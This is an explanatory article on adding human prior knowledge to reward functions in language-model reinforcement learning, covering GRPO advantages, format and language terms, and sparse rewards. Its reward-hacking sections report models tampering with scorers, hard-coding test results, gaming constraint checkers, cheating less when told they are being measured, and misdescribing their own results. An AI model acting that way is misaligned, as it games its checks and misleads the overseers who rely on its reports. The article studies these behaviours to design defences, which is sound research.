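# Adding human prior knowledge to reward functions in language-model reinforcement learning

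## Rewards in language-model training and what it means to add prior knowledge

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by scoring its actions. The score is called the reward, and a training algorithm makes actions with high rewards more likely. Large language models usually go through two other stages of training first. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate sample answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't need sample answers, only a way to score what the model writes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, where the scores came from a model of human preferences.

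In mathematics and programming, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. Designers usually know much more about what good work looks like. Adding prior knowledge means turning some of what they know into extra terms that raise the reward for a readable layout or a sound intermediate step, or lower it for a forbidden shortcut. Researchers have long called this reward shaping.

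### The training loop

A language model writes one token at a time. It uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the language model is the policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the model's weights. As Yang and colleagues note, appending a token has a deterministic result, so all the randomness comes from the draw. The same prompt can yield a correct solution on one attempt and a wrong one on the next, and the algorithm learns from the difference.

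In each training step, the software takes a batch of prompts, samples several responses to each from the current policy, scores every response, and updates the weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Each step used 32 questions and 16 responses per question, or 512 responses to score. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million responses, some of them potentially tens of thousands of tokens long. Nobody could read them all, so the scoring has to be automatic.

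An outcome reward scores only the final result, and the checker is the program or model that assigns that score. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a simple checker that returns 1 if the response's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if not. DeepSeek also used fixed rules to check R1-Zero's results. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a rule could find it and compare it with the reference answer; for programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. When no rule can check the result, developers may use an LLM judge, a language model that they prompt to score another model's work.

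*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the outcome reward as zero at every token except the last, where it equals the score of the whole response. A 10,000-token solution therefore gets a single score, which does not indicate which tokens deserved credit. A process reward gives a score at the end of each intermediate step or turn, and a separately trained model often supplies that score.

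### From rewards to updates

The algorithm that appears most often in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and measures each response against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network. It compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt, using a quantity called the group-relative advantage:

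A = (R − μ) / σ

Here R is the reward of one response, μ is the mean reward of its group, and σ is the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy gives four responses to a problem and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the correct response is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below. For rewards of 0 and 1, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, the population standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct responses. Here σ is √0.1875, or about 0.433. Dividing each response's difference from the mean by σ gives an advantage of about 1.73 for the correct response and about −0.58 for each of the others.

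Every token in a response then receives that response's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the correct solution more probable in their contexts and the tokens of the three wrong solutions less probable, even those in sensible steps. GRPO limits the size of each change by clipping the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities and by penalising the policy for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

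The advantages depend on the variant of the formula. With the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, the same group gives 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) notes this dependence and sets a small minimum for σ to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are identical. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by σ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) attributes it to Liu and colleagues, who had found that the division skews training according to how hard each question is. In a group of 16 like DeepSeek's, a single correct response gets an advantage of about 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it.

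An added reward term therefore changes training only when responses to the same prompt score differently on it. If all four responses earn the same bonus, the group's mean reward rises by the same amount, and the bonus cancels out of every advantage.

### What a designer asserts by adding a term

The usual way to add knowledge is to add numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the new reward as the original reward plus a shaping function, whose main purpose is to supply feedback along the way when the original reward comes only at the end. With several terms, each with its own weight, the general form is:

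R = R_outcome + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

or R_outcome + Σ wᵢrᵢ for short. Each rᵢ is an auxiliary term, meaning any reward term that a designer adds to the outcome reward to express prior knowledge about good work. A process reward is one example. Yang and colleagues list others that researchers have tried, including response length, format, style, grammar and readability.

Even training runs known for relying on outcomes tend to have such a term. The reward for DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for enclosing the reasoning in designated tags, although DeepSeek describes it as based solely on correct final answers. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a third term, the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language, because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese.

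A designer who adds a term rᵢ to the reward assumes that rᵢ, as the program computes it, tracks the quality the designer has in mind. DeepSeek, for example, wanted readable reasoning and measured the proportion of target-language words. The two usually go together, but fluent nonsense written entirely in the target language would also get the maximum score. The designer also makes a value judgment in choosing the term's weight, which sets how much the extra quality counts relative to a correct result.

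A small calculation shows how much the exchange rate can matter. Suppose that, of the same four responses, the correct one lacks the required tags and two of the wrong ones have them.

| Response | Outcome only | Format term, weight 1 | Format term, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no tags | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1.69 |
| Wrong, with tags | −0.58 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| Wrong, with tags | −0.58 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
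| Wrong, no tags | −0.58 | −1.73 | −0.91 |

The entries are advantages. When the correctness and format terms have equal weight, the update reinforces a wrong answer in the right format as strongly as a right answer in the wrong format. When the format term has a weight of 0.2, the correct answer keeps nearly all of its lead, and the format term mostly separates the wrong answers from one another.

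It also matters why the designer wants the quality. Some terms reward a quality that is valuable in itself. DeepSeek tested its language term by training with and without it, found that the term slightly lowered performance, and kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. That choice is coherent because the term was never meant to improve accuracy. Other terms reward a means to the result. For example, a designer might reward a model for checking its work, believing that checking leads to more correct answers. If accuracy falls after such a term is added, either the belief was wrong or the term measures checking badly. A designer who has not decided which kind of term they are adding will have trouble judging afterwards whether it worked.

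### Other places to put the same knowledge

Designers can add prior knowledge outside the reward, and the prompt is often the easiest place to do so. DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero instructed the model to reason first and then answer, with each part in its own tags. The reward also enforced this format, which may have been unnecessary. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, Hu and colleagues found that models with well-designed prompts quickly learned the desired format from an accuracy reward alone.

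Demonstrations are another way to add prior knowledge. Before training R1 with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of conversational, easy-to-follow reasoning to give the model a more readable starting point than R1-Zero had. An example can convey many qualities at once, including some that are hard to write as a formula. However, DeepSeek objects to relying on examples, arguing that a model that imitates human reasoning inherits its limits. For the same reason, the company left the content of R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained, hypothesizing that human-defined patterns would narrow what the model tried.

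A designer can also build knowledge into the environment or the set of available actions. Yang and colleagues describe grammar-constrained decoding, in which the software blocks any token that would break a required syntax. This guarantees valid output, whereas a format reward only makes it more likely. A developer can also make test files read-only, so that a coding agent cannot edit them and no penalty for editing them is needed.

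Slightly wrong knowledge does more damage in a reward term than in a prompt, where a clumsy sentence makes the response somewhat worse. The reward term is used in millions of comparisons, and each update moves the policy towards whatever the term actually rewards.

### The boat race

The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an agent that had learned to play it. Most people would say that the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward and assumed that it would reflect the aim of finishing.

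The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in its title for much the same thing, behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A designer had placed the targets along the route as an aid, where a player heading for the finish would meet them, so Krakovna and colleagues class the reward for hitting them as a shaping reward. The reward reflected the sound knowledge that boats doing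 well in the race pass these points, but it left out that each target should count only once, on the way to the finish. A bonus for finishing might not have fixed the problem, because it would have had to exceed everything the boat could collect by circling in the time available.

Specification risk is the risk that a reward term, as written, rewards something other than what its author meant. This gap exists before training begins, and reward hacking can follow when a policy finds it. Outcome rewards also carry this risk. Krakovna and colleagues cite a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. They add that a stronger learning algorithm can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss, so a term that was harmless with one model may not be harmless with its successor.

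Each shaping term added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit, as Yang and colleagues argue. Potential-based shaping is a mathematical exception because it rewards only changes in a score assigned to states, which leaves the best policy unchanged, but most terms that designers write for language models do not have that form. The boat-race agent is a single example, so it does not show how often such terms fail. OpenAI also wrote that imperfect proxies often work well. Most of the remedies it suggested used human knowledge in other forms, such as human feedback on the agent's behaviour or demonstrations by people, nearly all of whom would have tried to finish the race.

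Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto take the strictest view, that the reward should express what the designer wants and never how to get it. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, they warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. They would put knowledge about method into the initial policy or the initial estimates of how good each position is. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. However, rewarding only the outcome leaves nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. A chess program that loses every game gets the same reward each time, and GRPO gives each answer in a group of four an advantage of zero if all four are wrong.

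## Deciding whether the outcome reward needs help

Every auxiliary term takes work to design and may reward the wrong behavior, so a designer should first identify what the outcome reward fails to do. The policy may succeed so rarely that the reward provides no learning signal. A single score for a long episode may credit good and bad steps alike. Or the checker may accept work that doesn't serve the task's purpose. An auxiliary term can help with any of these problems, but another fix is often better.

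### When almost every attempt fails

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, and the software samples G responses independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^G and the chance that all succeed is p^G. In both cases, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. With a success rate of 1 percent and groups of eight, about 92 percent of groups contain no success (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.923). The table gives the share of uninformative groups for other success rates and group sizes.

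| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

When the policy has a 1 percent success rate, it can learn from only about two or three problems in a batch of 32 if it writes responses in groups of eight per problem. Larger groups help, but the policy would have to write 69 responses per problem for an even chance of at least one success. Problems with a 99 percent success rate are just as uninformative, because about 92 percent of groups of eight contain no failure.

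Success rates fall to these low levels quickly as tasks get longer. Yang and colleagues point out that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. A policy that gets each step right 90 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes a 44-step task about 1 percent of the time.

But an average success rate can mislead. A 1 percent average might mean the policy solves every problem once in a hundred tries, or that it always solves one problem in a hundred and never the rest. In the first case, about 8 percent of groups of eight provide a training signal, so training can start. In the second, no group of any size does. A designer can tell the two cases apart by sampling each problem many times before training. If enough problems have intermediate success rates, the easiest remedy may be to train on those first. Yang and colleagues describe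 this as curriculum learning, which controls the difficulty of the problems or the point from which the policy starts.

An auxiliary term supplies the missing signal by ranking the failures, which gives it more influence than its weight suggests. Suppose all eight responses in a group fail and one earns a bonus of 0.2. The mean reward is 0.025, the standard deviation is about 0.066, and that response gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer in a group of eight would get. A bonus of 0.002 would also produce this advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, unless the training code sets a minimum for the standard deviation. At a 1 percent success rate, the auxiliary term alone would determine the advantages in most groups, so it should reward something that leads to success.

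### One score for a long episode

A coding agent might take 40 actions, make one fatal mistake at the 30th, and fail its tests. GRPO then makes the 29 sound actions before the mistake less likely. It also reinforces pointless actions in successful episodes. These errors partly average out over many samples, because sound actions appear more often in successful episodes than in failed ones.

Sullivan and Koller (2025) make this averaging exact in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. For responses that begin with the same tokens, they prove that GRPO with an outcome reward makes the same update as an algorithm that scores each shared stretch of text by the average outcome of the responses containing it. Suppose that in a group of four, responses 1, 2 and 3 share an opening, response 4 starts differently, and only responses 1 and 2 are correct. The mean reward and the standard deviation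 are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The shared opening appears in three responses, where its advantages total 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, or 1/3 per appearance. A process reward that scored the opening by how often it led to success would give it 2/3, which normalizes to the same value, (2/3 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1/3.

The proof assumes that the training code averages the loss over tokens and makes one update per batch. It also requires responses that overlap, and Sullivan and Koller report that they often do when a small model trains on mathematics problems. They also found a flaw in the implicit credit. In one of their examples, a successful response shares its opening with others that did badly, so GRPO makes that opening less likely, which also makes the successful response less likely. Correcting for how many responses share each stretch of text roughly doubled training speed and raised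 accuracy, without a separate process reward model.

This result weakens the case for a process reward more in some settings than in others. The theorem describes credit that GRPO already gives, so it adds no information to the outcome rewards. If every response in a group fails, the implicit step scores are all equal and the advantages remain zero. The overlap must also match token for token, so two agents that find the same bug but describe it differently share no credit from the first differing word onwards. In a long episode, that can leave most of the text with only outcome-level credit.

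Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, offer another kind of evidence that a model can learn to judge steps from outcome rewards alone. They trained models to judge solutions rather than write them. Each model read a problem and a candidate solution, reasoned in writing, labelled every step as valid or not, and then said whether the solution was correct. The reward was 1 if this final verdict was right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first faulty step in a mathematical solution. Training on only 3,200 examples raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2.

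Fan and colleagues explain the gain with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning Z must reveal about the correctness of the steps, Y:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

Here D is whether the solution is correct, and R is what the model has worked out from reading the solution, before it reasons. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about D that remains after reading. The second grows with the model's error rate P_e, as long as P_e is below one half. The third is the uncertainty about D that would remain even if the model knew which steps were valid. This third term is small in mathematics, because valid steps nearly guarantee a correct answer. It can be larger for agents, because an agent can fail without taking any clearly wrong step, for instance by never looking for a piece of evidence.

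The experiments fit this account. On a comparable test with agent episodes, the same model improved only from 43.7 to 49.1 percent. Written reasoning also mattered. When Fan and colleagues had a model output only labels, its step-finding improved by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. One weaker model kept getting better at the verdict while its step labels got worse, apparently because it had learned to guess the verdict without checking the steps. These results suggest that outcome rewards teach step-level judgment where each step's validity largely determines the result, but they don't show that a policy that solves tasks gets the right credit for each action. Process rewards are still most needed in long agent tasks.

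### When the checker accepts the wrong work

More samples can reduce the first two faults, but they make this one worse because they give the policy more chances to find what the checker will accept. In instruction following, for example, a user's message often combines a request with constraints, such as a word limit or a required phrase. Programs can check many constraints with little compute, so developers use those checks to test and train models. The checks don't measure whether the response answers the request.

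Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this omission in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They gave frontier models requests from the IFBench benchmark with and without the added constraints. A program checked the constraints, and three language models rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request. Without a constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation of one topic scored 9.33. When told to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers.

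That comparison can't show that training caused the problem, so Yoon and colleagues also trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on about 95,000 constrained requests. With the checker's score as the only reward, the models went from meeting the constraints on an average of 27.0 percent of test prompts to 44.9 percent, but response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where a model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, and by 1.26 points even on prompts where it passed both times. The drop was largest for constraints on individual words, the hardest kind, where responses also became much shorter.

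Yoon and colleagues' correction is based on the probability of a response y given both the request x and the constraints c, which is proportional to p(c | y, x) × p(y | x). The checker's score stands in for the first factor, which measures how well the response meets the constraints. The reward leaves out the second factor, which is how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone. A frozen copy of the starting model can estimate this factor as an average log-likelihood per token, ℓ. Before training, Yoon and colleagues had that model answer each prompt with and without the constraints. They used the log-likelihood of the answer with constraints as a lower bound, ℓ₀, and that of the answer without them as an upper bound, ℓ₁.

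| Log-likelihood of the response given the request alone | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | Checker's score |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | Checker's score, plus 0.1 if that score is above zero |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

With this reward, called CALIF, the models met the constraints on 34.6 percent of prompts, and average quality was 4.59, slightly above its starting level. On three other benchmarks, which score responses against written criteria, the models improved on their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 of 45 after training on the checker alone. CALIF lost more than half of the gain in constraints met, though some of the lost gain consisted of empty answers. Strengthening GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the reference model did not achieve the same result. In the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to restore quality raised the share of constraints met only from 22.2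 to 23.0 percent. All the quality ratings come from language models and so reflect those models' preferences, but a drop of a third is large, and the problem in the example above is clear without a judge.

### How often current models hack rewards

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected as cheating, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The table's figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on the same results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються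 шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

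Reinforcement learning probably contributes to such behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested exploited flaws in their tasks, and that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially raised the rate. But the spread in Gray Swan's results suggests that high rates are avoidable. We can't tell from the rates alone whether the developers with the lowest rates achieved them with reward terms, better checkers or something else.

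The lowest figures may also understate how often the models cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick test, which it calls very tentative, in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. On peralice's wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, well above their rates in Gray Swan's test.

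A cheating rate that is tolerable in a finished product can do serious damage in training. If the policy never solves a task honestly but can cheat on 1 percent of attempts, about 8 percent of groups of eight will contain a success, and every success will be a cheat. A lone cheat in a group will get an advantage of 2.65. This is most likely on hard tasks, where honest successes are rare. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on difficult cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode and found cheating in 37.1 percent of all passes. If a developer had used those passes as rewards, more than a third of the reinforced attempts would have involved cheating.

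### Can prior knowledge prevent reward hacking?

The argument for auxiliary terms as a defence is that designers can foresee the shortcuts a policy might take and write a score that is lower for a shortcut than for honest work. Adding this score to the outcome reward makes shortcuts less rewarding, so training moves the policy away from them. The argument also depends on the score staying accurate while the policy trains against it.

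Designers can foresee shortcuts of a familiar kind. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted past cases of reward hacking into eight recurring flaws in benchmark design and turned these into a checklist for designers. Yoon and colleagues likewise knew which failure to correct because they had seen it in models that others had released. Much of what designers call foresight is experience from earlier training runs, which works just as well.

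Lists of known shortcuts have gaps, though. Kouremetis also tested prompts that forbade cheating. The strictest, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some warnings. Some cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. Kouremetis put these rules in prompts and did not train the models on them. In training, a policy has many thousands of attempts to find whatever the list omits, so the gaps are likely to matter more.

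Designers can write a score for a shortcut only if it leaves evidence the score can use. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming tasks in which they could easily hard-code the expected test results or edit the test files. An LLM judge was highly effective at spotting the unambiguous cases, and a program can detect an edited file. Whether other actions are violations depends on facts outside the transcript. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, described by Faisal, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. A score for that behaviour would need information about who needed which file.

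Asking the model is not a reliable substitute. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). People can misjudge as well. When an automatic grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, peralice first assumed that the grader had a bug, but then looked more closely and found that the model had described its solutions with numbers slightly but materially different from those in its code.

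The last assumption, that the score stays accurate under training, is the weakest. Yoon and colleagues first tested it by rewarding the missing likelihood directly, limited only by the small size of the bonus. They also tested their final reward without one of its two bounds. The results are for the smallest model.

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality (1–10) | Log-likelihood | Tokens per response |
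|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker and direct likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the direct bonus, log-likelihood rose well above its starting level, but the policy achieved this by repeating predictable phrases, and quality ended up lower than with the checker alone. Likelihood had been a fair sign of a real answer when Yoon and colleagues compared existing models, but it stopped being one once the policy could earn reward by raising it. Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Khalaf and colleagues of a similar pattern in a different setting. When software uses an imperfect score to steer an already trained model's outputs, true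 performance first improves as the steering gets stronger and then declines. CALIF avoided the decline because it gave no reward for likelihood beyond the level of the starting model's own answers.

### The case for leaving the reward alone

The direct bonus illustrates Yang and colleagues' objection that every added term gives the policy something new to exploit. They argue that a sparse outcome reward is harder to hack because it offers fewer degrees of freedom. Terms that look sensible to people can also teach the policy to fake the desired behavior. For example, a reward for rigorous reasoning might lead a policy to insert transition words and logical markers without doing the reasoning. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, DeepSeek trained R1 without a process reward model because checkable answers seemed to give enough signal and because the policy could hack such a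 model step by step.

The objection to extra reward terms is strongest when the checker captures the whole purpose of the task. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the proof is correct, so an extra term for elegant steps can only compete with correctness. The objection is weaker when the checker captures only part of the purpose. In the instruction-following experiments, the policy thoroughly hacked the checker even though it was the only reward. The number of terms matters less than whether a new term is easier to exploit than the flaw it fixes. By that standard, the direct bonus failed and CALIF succeeded, though both use the same knowledge and add at most 0.1 to the reward. Yang and colleagues conclude that designers should develop added terms together with defences against exploiting them, rather than reject shaping.

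### Repairing the checker or the environment

A penalty leaves the reward for a shortcut in place and has to outweigh it. If the designer can change the checker so that the shortcut no longer passes, the shortcut earns no reward and there is no penalty weight to choose. Changing the checker is usually better when the checker is wrong, for example when it accepts an edited test file or a hard-coded answer. NIST, the US standards agency, says that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent reward hacking. Wang and colleagues automated part of the search for flaws with BenchJack, which directs coding agents to look for ways to cheat a benchmark. A training team can search its own tasks in the same way before the policy finds the flaws.

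Some obvious repairs achieve little. Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests, which the agent never sees, detected hardly any more cheating than their other methods. A stricter checker can also reject good work, which lowers the success rate and brings back the problem of groups with no signal. Repairs and penalties both require the designer to foresee flaws, but overlooking a flaw when making repairs leaves the reward no worse than before, while a faulty reward term adds a new incentive.

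Changing the environment works well against shortcuts that depend on access to information. Many of the models that Kouremetis tested searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from files in the test infrastructure. Cutting the network connection and moving those files would stop both, even in models that ignore instructions. Agents that work together can also see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's submission. When agents could see a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34 percent cheated, so rejection did not contain the cheating. Removing cheats from the shared record would work better than labeling them.

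Neither kind of repair is enough when no program can check the purpose, as with an open-ended request. The designer must then add a judgment of quality to the reward, either as a bounded term like CALIF or through an LLM judge. Yoon and colleagues compared the two on two of their models. Quality was higher with a 30-billion-parameter judge, which gave the bonus to responses it rated above average, than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23 for one model and 5.32 against 4.95 for the other). Part of that lead may come from using the same judging prompt for training and evaluation. The judge-trained models also met fewer constraints. The judge had to rate responses throughout training, whereas CALIF needed at most one extra pass through a model already in memory.

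## Writing human knowledge as reward terms

The simplest auxiliary terms score each response once, after the model finishes it. Designers use them to reward format, language consistency, suitable length, correct tool use and adherence to criteria written by experts.

### Format

A format term usually takes one of two values:

r_format = 1 if the response has the required layout, and 0 (or −1) if not

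A reward term for following a fixed layout encodes the belief that such a layout makes work easier to check and read. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek wanted the reasoning clearly separated from the answer so that researchers could study it. Yang and colleagues note that regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, can verify a layout. This check takes very little compute, but it can test only the text's form.

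Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, recorded how a policy behaved when the pattern was too loose. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model had to use the islanders' statements to identify the knights and knaves, with its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its conclusion inside another. Under the early rules, the model sometimes skipped the reasoning or put it in the answer section. It guessed repeatedly, added nonsense next to the answer, and arranged correct answers so that the program could not extract them. It also went back to reasoning after it had answered, or filled the reasoning section with a copy of the question or the words "thinking process here".

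Xie and colleagues tightened the rules as these cases came up. Each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, the program had to be able to extract the conclusion, and the reasoning section had to contain genuine reasoning. The program checked the answer only after the layout had passed. The researchers also recommend ending the prompt with the opening reasoning tag, so that the model starts inside the reasoning section.

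| Response | Format score | Answer score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right layout, right answer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right layout, wrong answer | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Right layout, no readable answer | 1 | −2 | −1 |

A response in the wrong layout got a format score of −1 and could not earn the 2 points for a correct answer.

Checking for genuine reasoning is harder than counting tags. A pattern can reject the phrase "thinking process here", but it will accept three paragraphs of plausible filler followed by a guess. The answer score makes that response unattractive. A blind guess about three islanders is right one time in eight, so in the correct format it averages about −0.06. With seven islanders the average falls to about −0.47, while a policy that solves the puzzle gets 3. A loose format term therefore does less harm when the outcome reward is hard to earn by guessing.

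Xie and colleagues call the final reward nearly unhackable, based on watching their own training runs. After training on fewer than 5,000 puzzles, their model's accuracy on puzzles with two to eight islanders rose from 19 to 89 percent. They did not report a run without the format term, so the gain can't be credited to that term alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a candidate starting model, kept breaking the required layout with blocks of Python code. Penalties for some of its formatting habits did not fully fix this, so they chose a different starting model.

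### Language consistency

DeepSeek's language term for R1, which it added to keep the reasoning readable, is a proportion:

r_language = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek tested the term on a 7-billion-parameter model that also tended to mix languages. Language consistency got steadily worse during training without the term and stayed stable with it. Scores on a mathematics benchmark were about the same in both runs, but scores on a coding benchmark were slightly lower with the term, a loss DeepSeek accepted.

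Xie and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that mixing languages harms reasoning and that rewards should penalise it. In their runs, responses containing certain words from other languages tended to get lower answer scores. But this compares responses from the same training run, and hard puzzles could cause both more mixing and mistakes. DeepSeek's evidence is stronger because it changed the reward and measured the result, and the term did not raise accuracy.

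Because the term is the proportion of words in the target language, padding raises it. A 200-word response with 20 foreign words scores 0.90. If the policy adds 200 words of filler in the target language, the score rises to 0.95, although the response still contains every foreign word. The term also needs exceptions for tasks such as translation, where good reasoning has to quote another language.

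### Why DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning

A short program can compute both the format and language terms. A learned reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict quality, would cover far more of what people care about. DeepSeek left such models out of the reward for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because of the risk of reward hacking and because retraining them as the language model changed would take a lot of compute and complicate the pipeline.

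DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests, such as writing, where no rule could judge the result. It trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, keeping the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length so that the model would not learn to favour long answers. Reward hacking still occurred in one run, where the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. To limit the problem, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. The run shows that removing a known bias from a reward model does not make it safe to optimise for long, though one run can't show how common the problem is.

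### Penalising responses that run too long

Training software cuts off any response that reaches a maximum length, and a response without a final answer normally counts as wrong. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, points out that this penalty adds noise, because some truncated responses contain sound reasoning and are only too long. The developers first left truncated responses out of the update. This raised their model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, from 30 to 36 percent.

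They then added a graduated penalty. With L for the response's length in tokens, it is:

- 0 if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 if L is above 20,480

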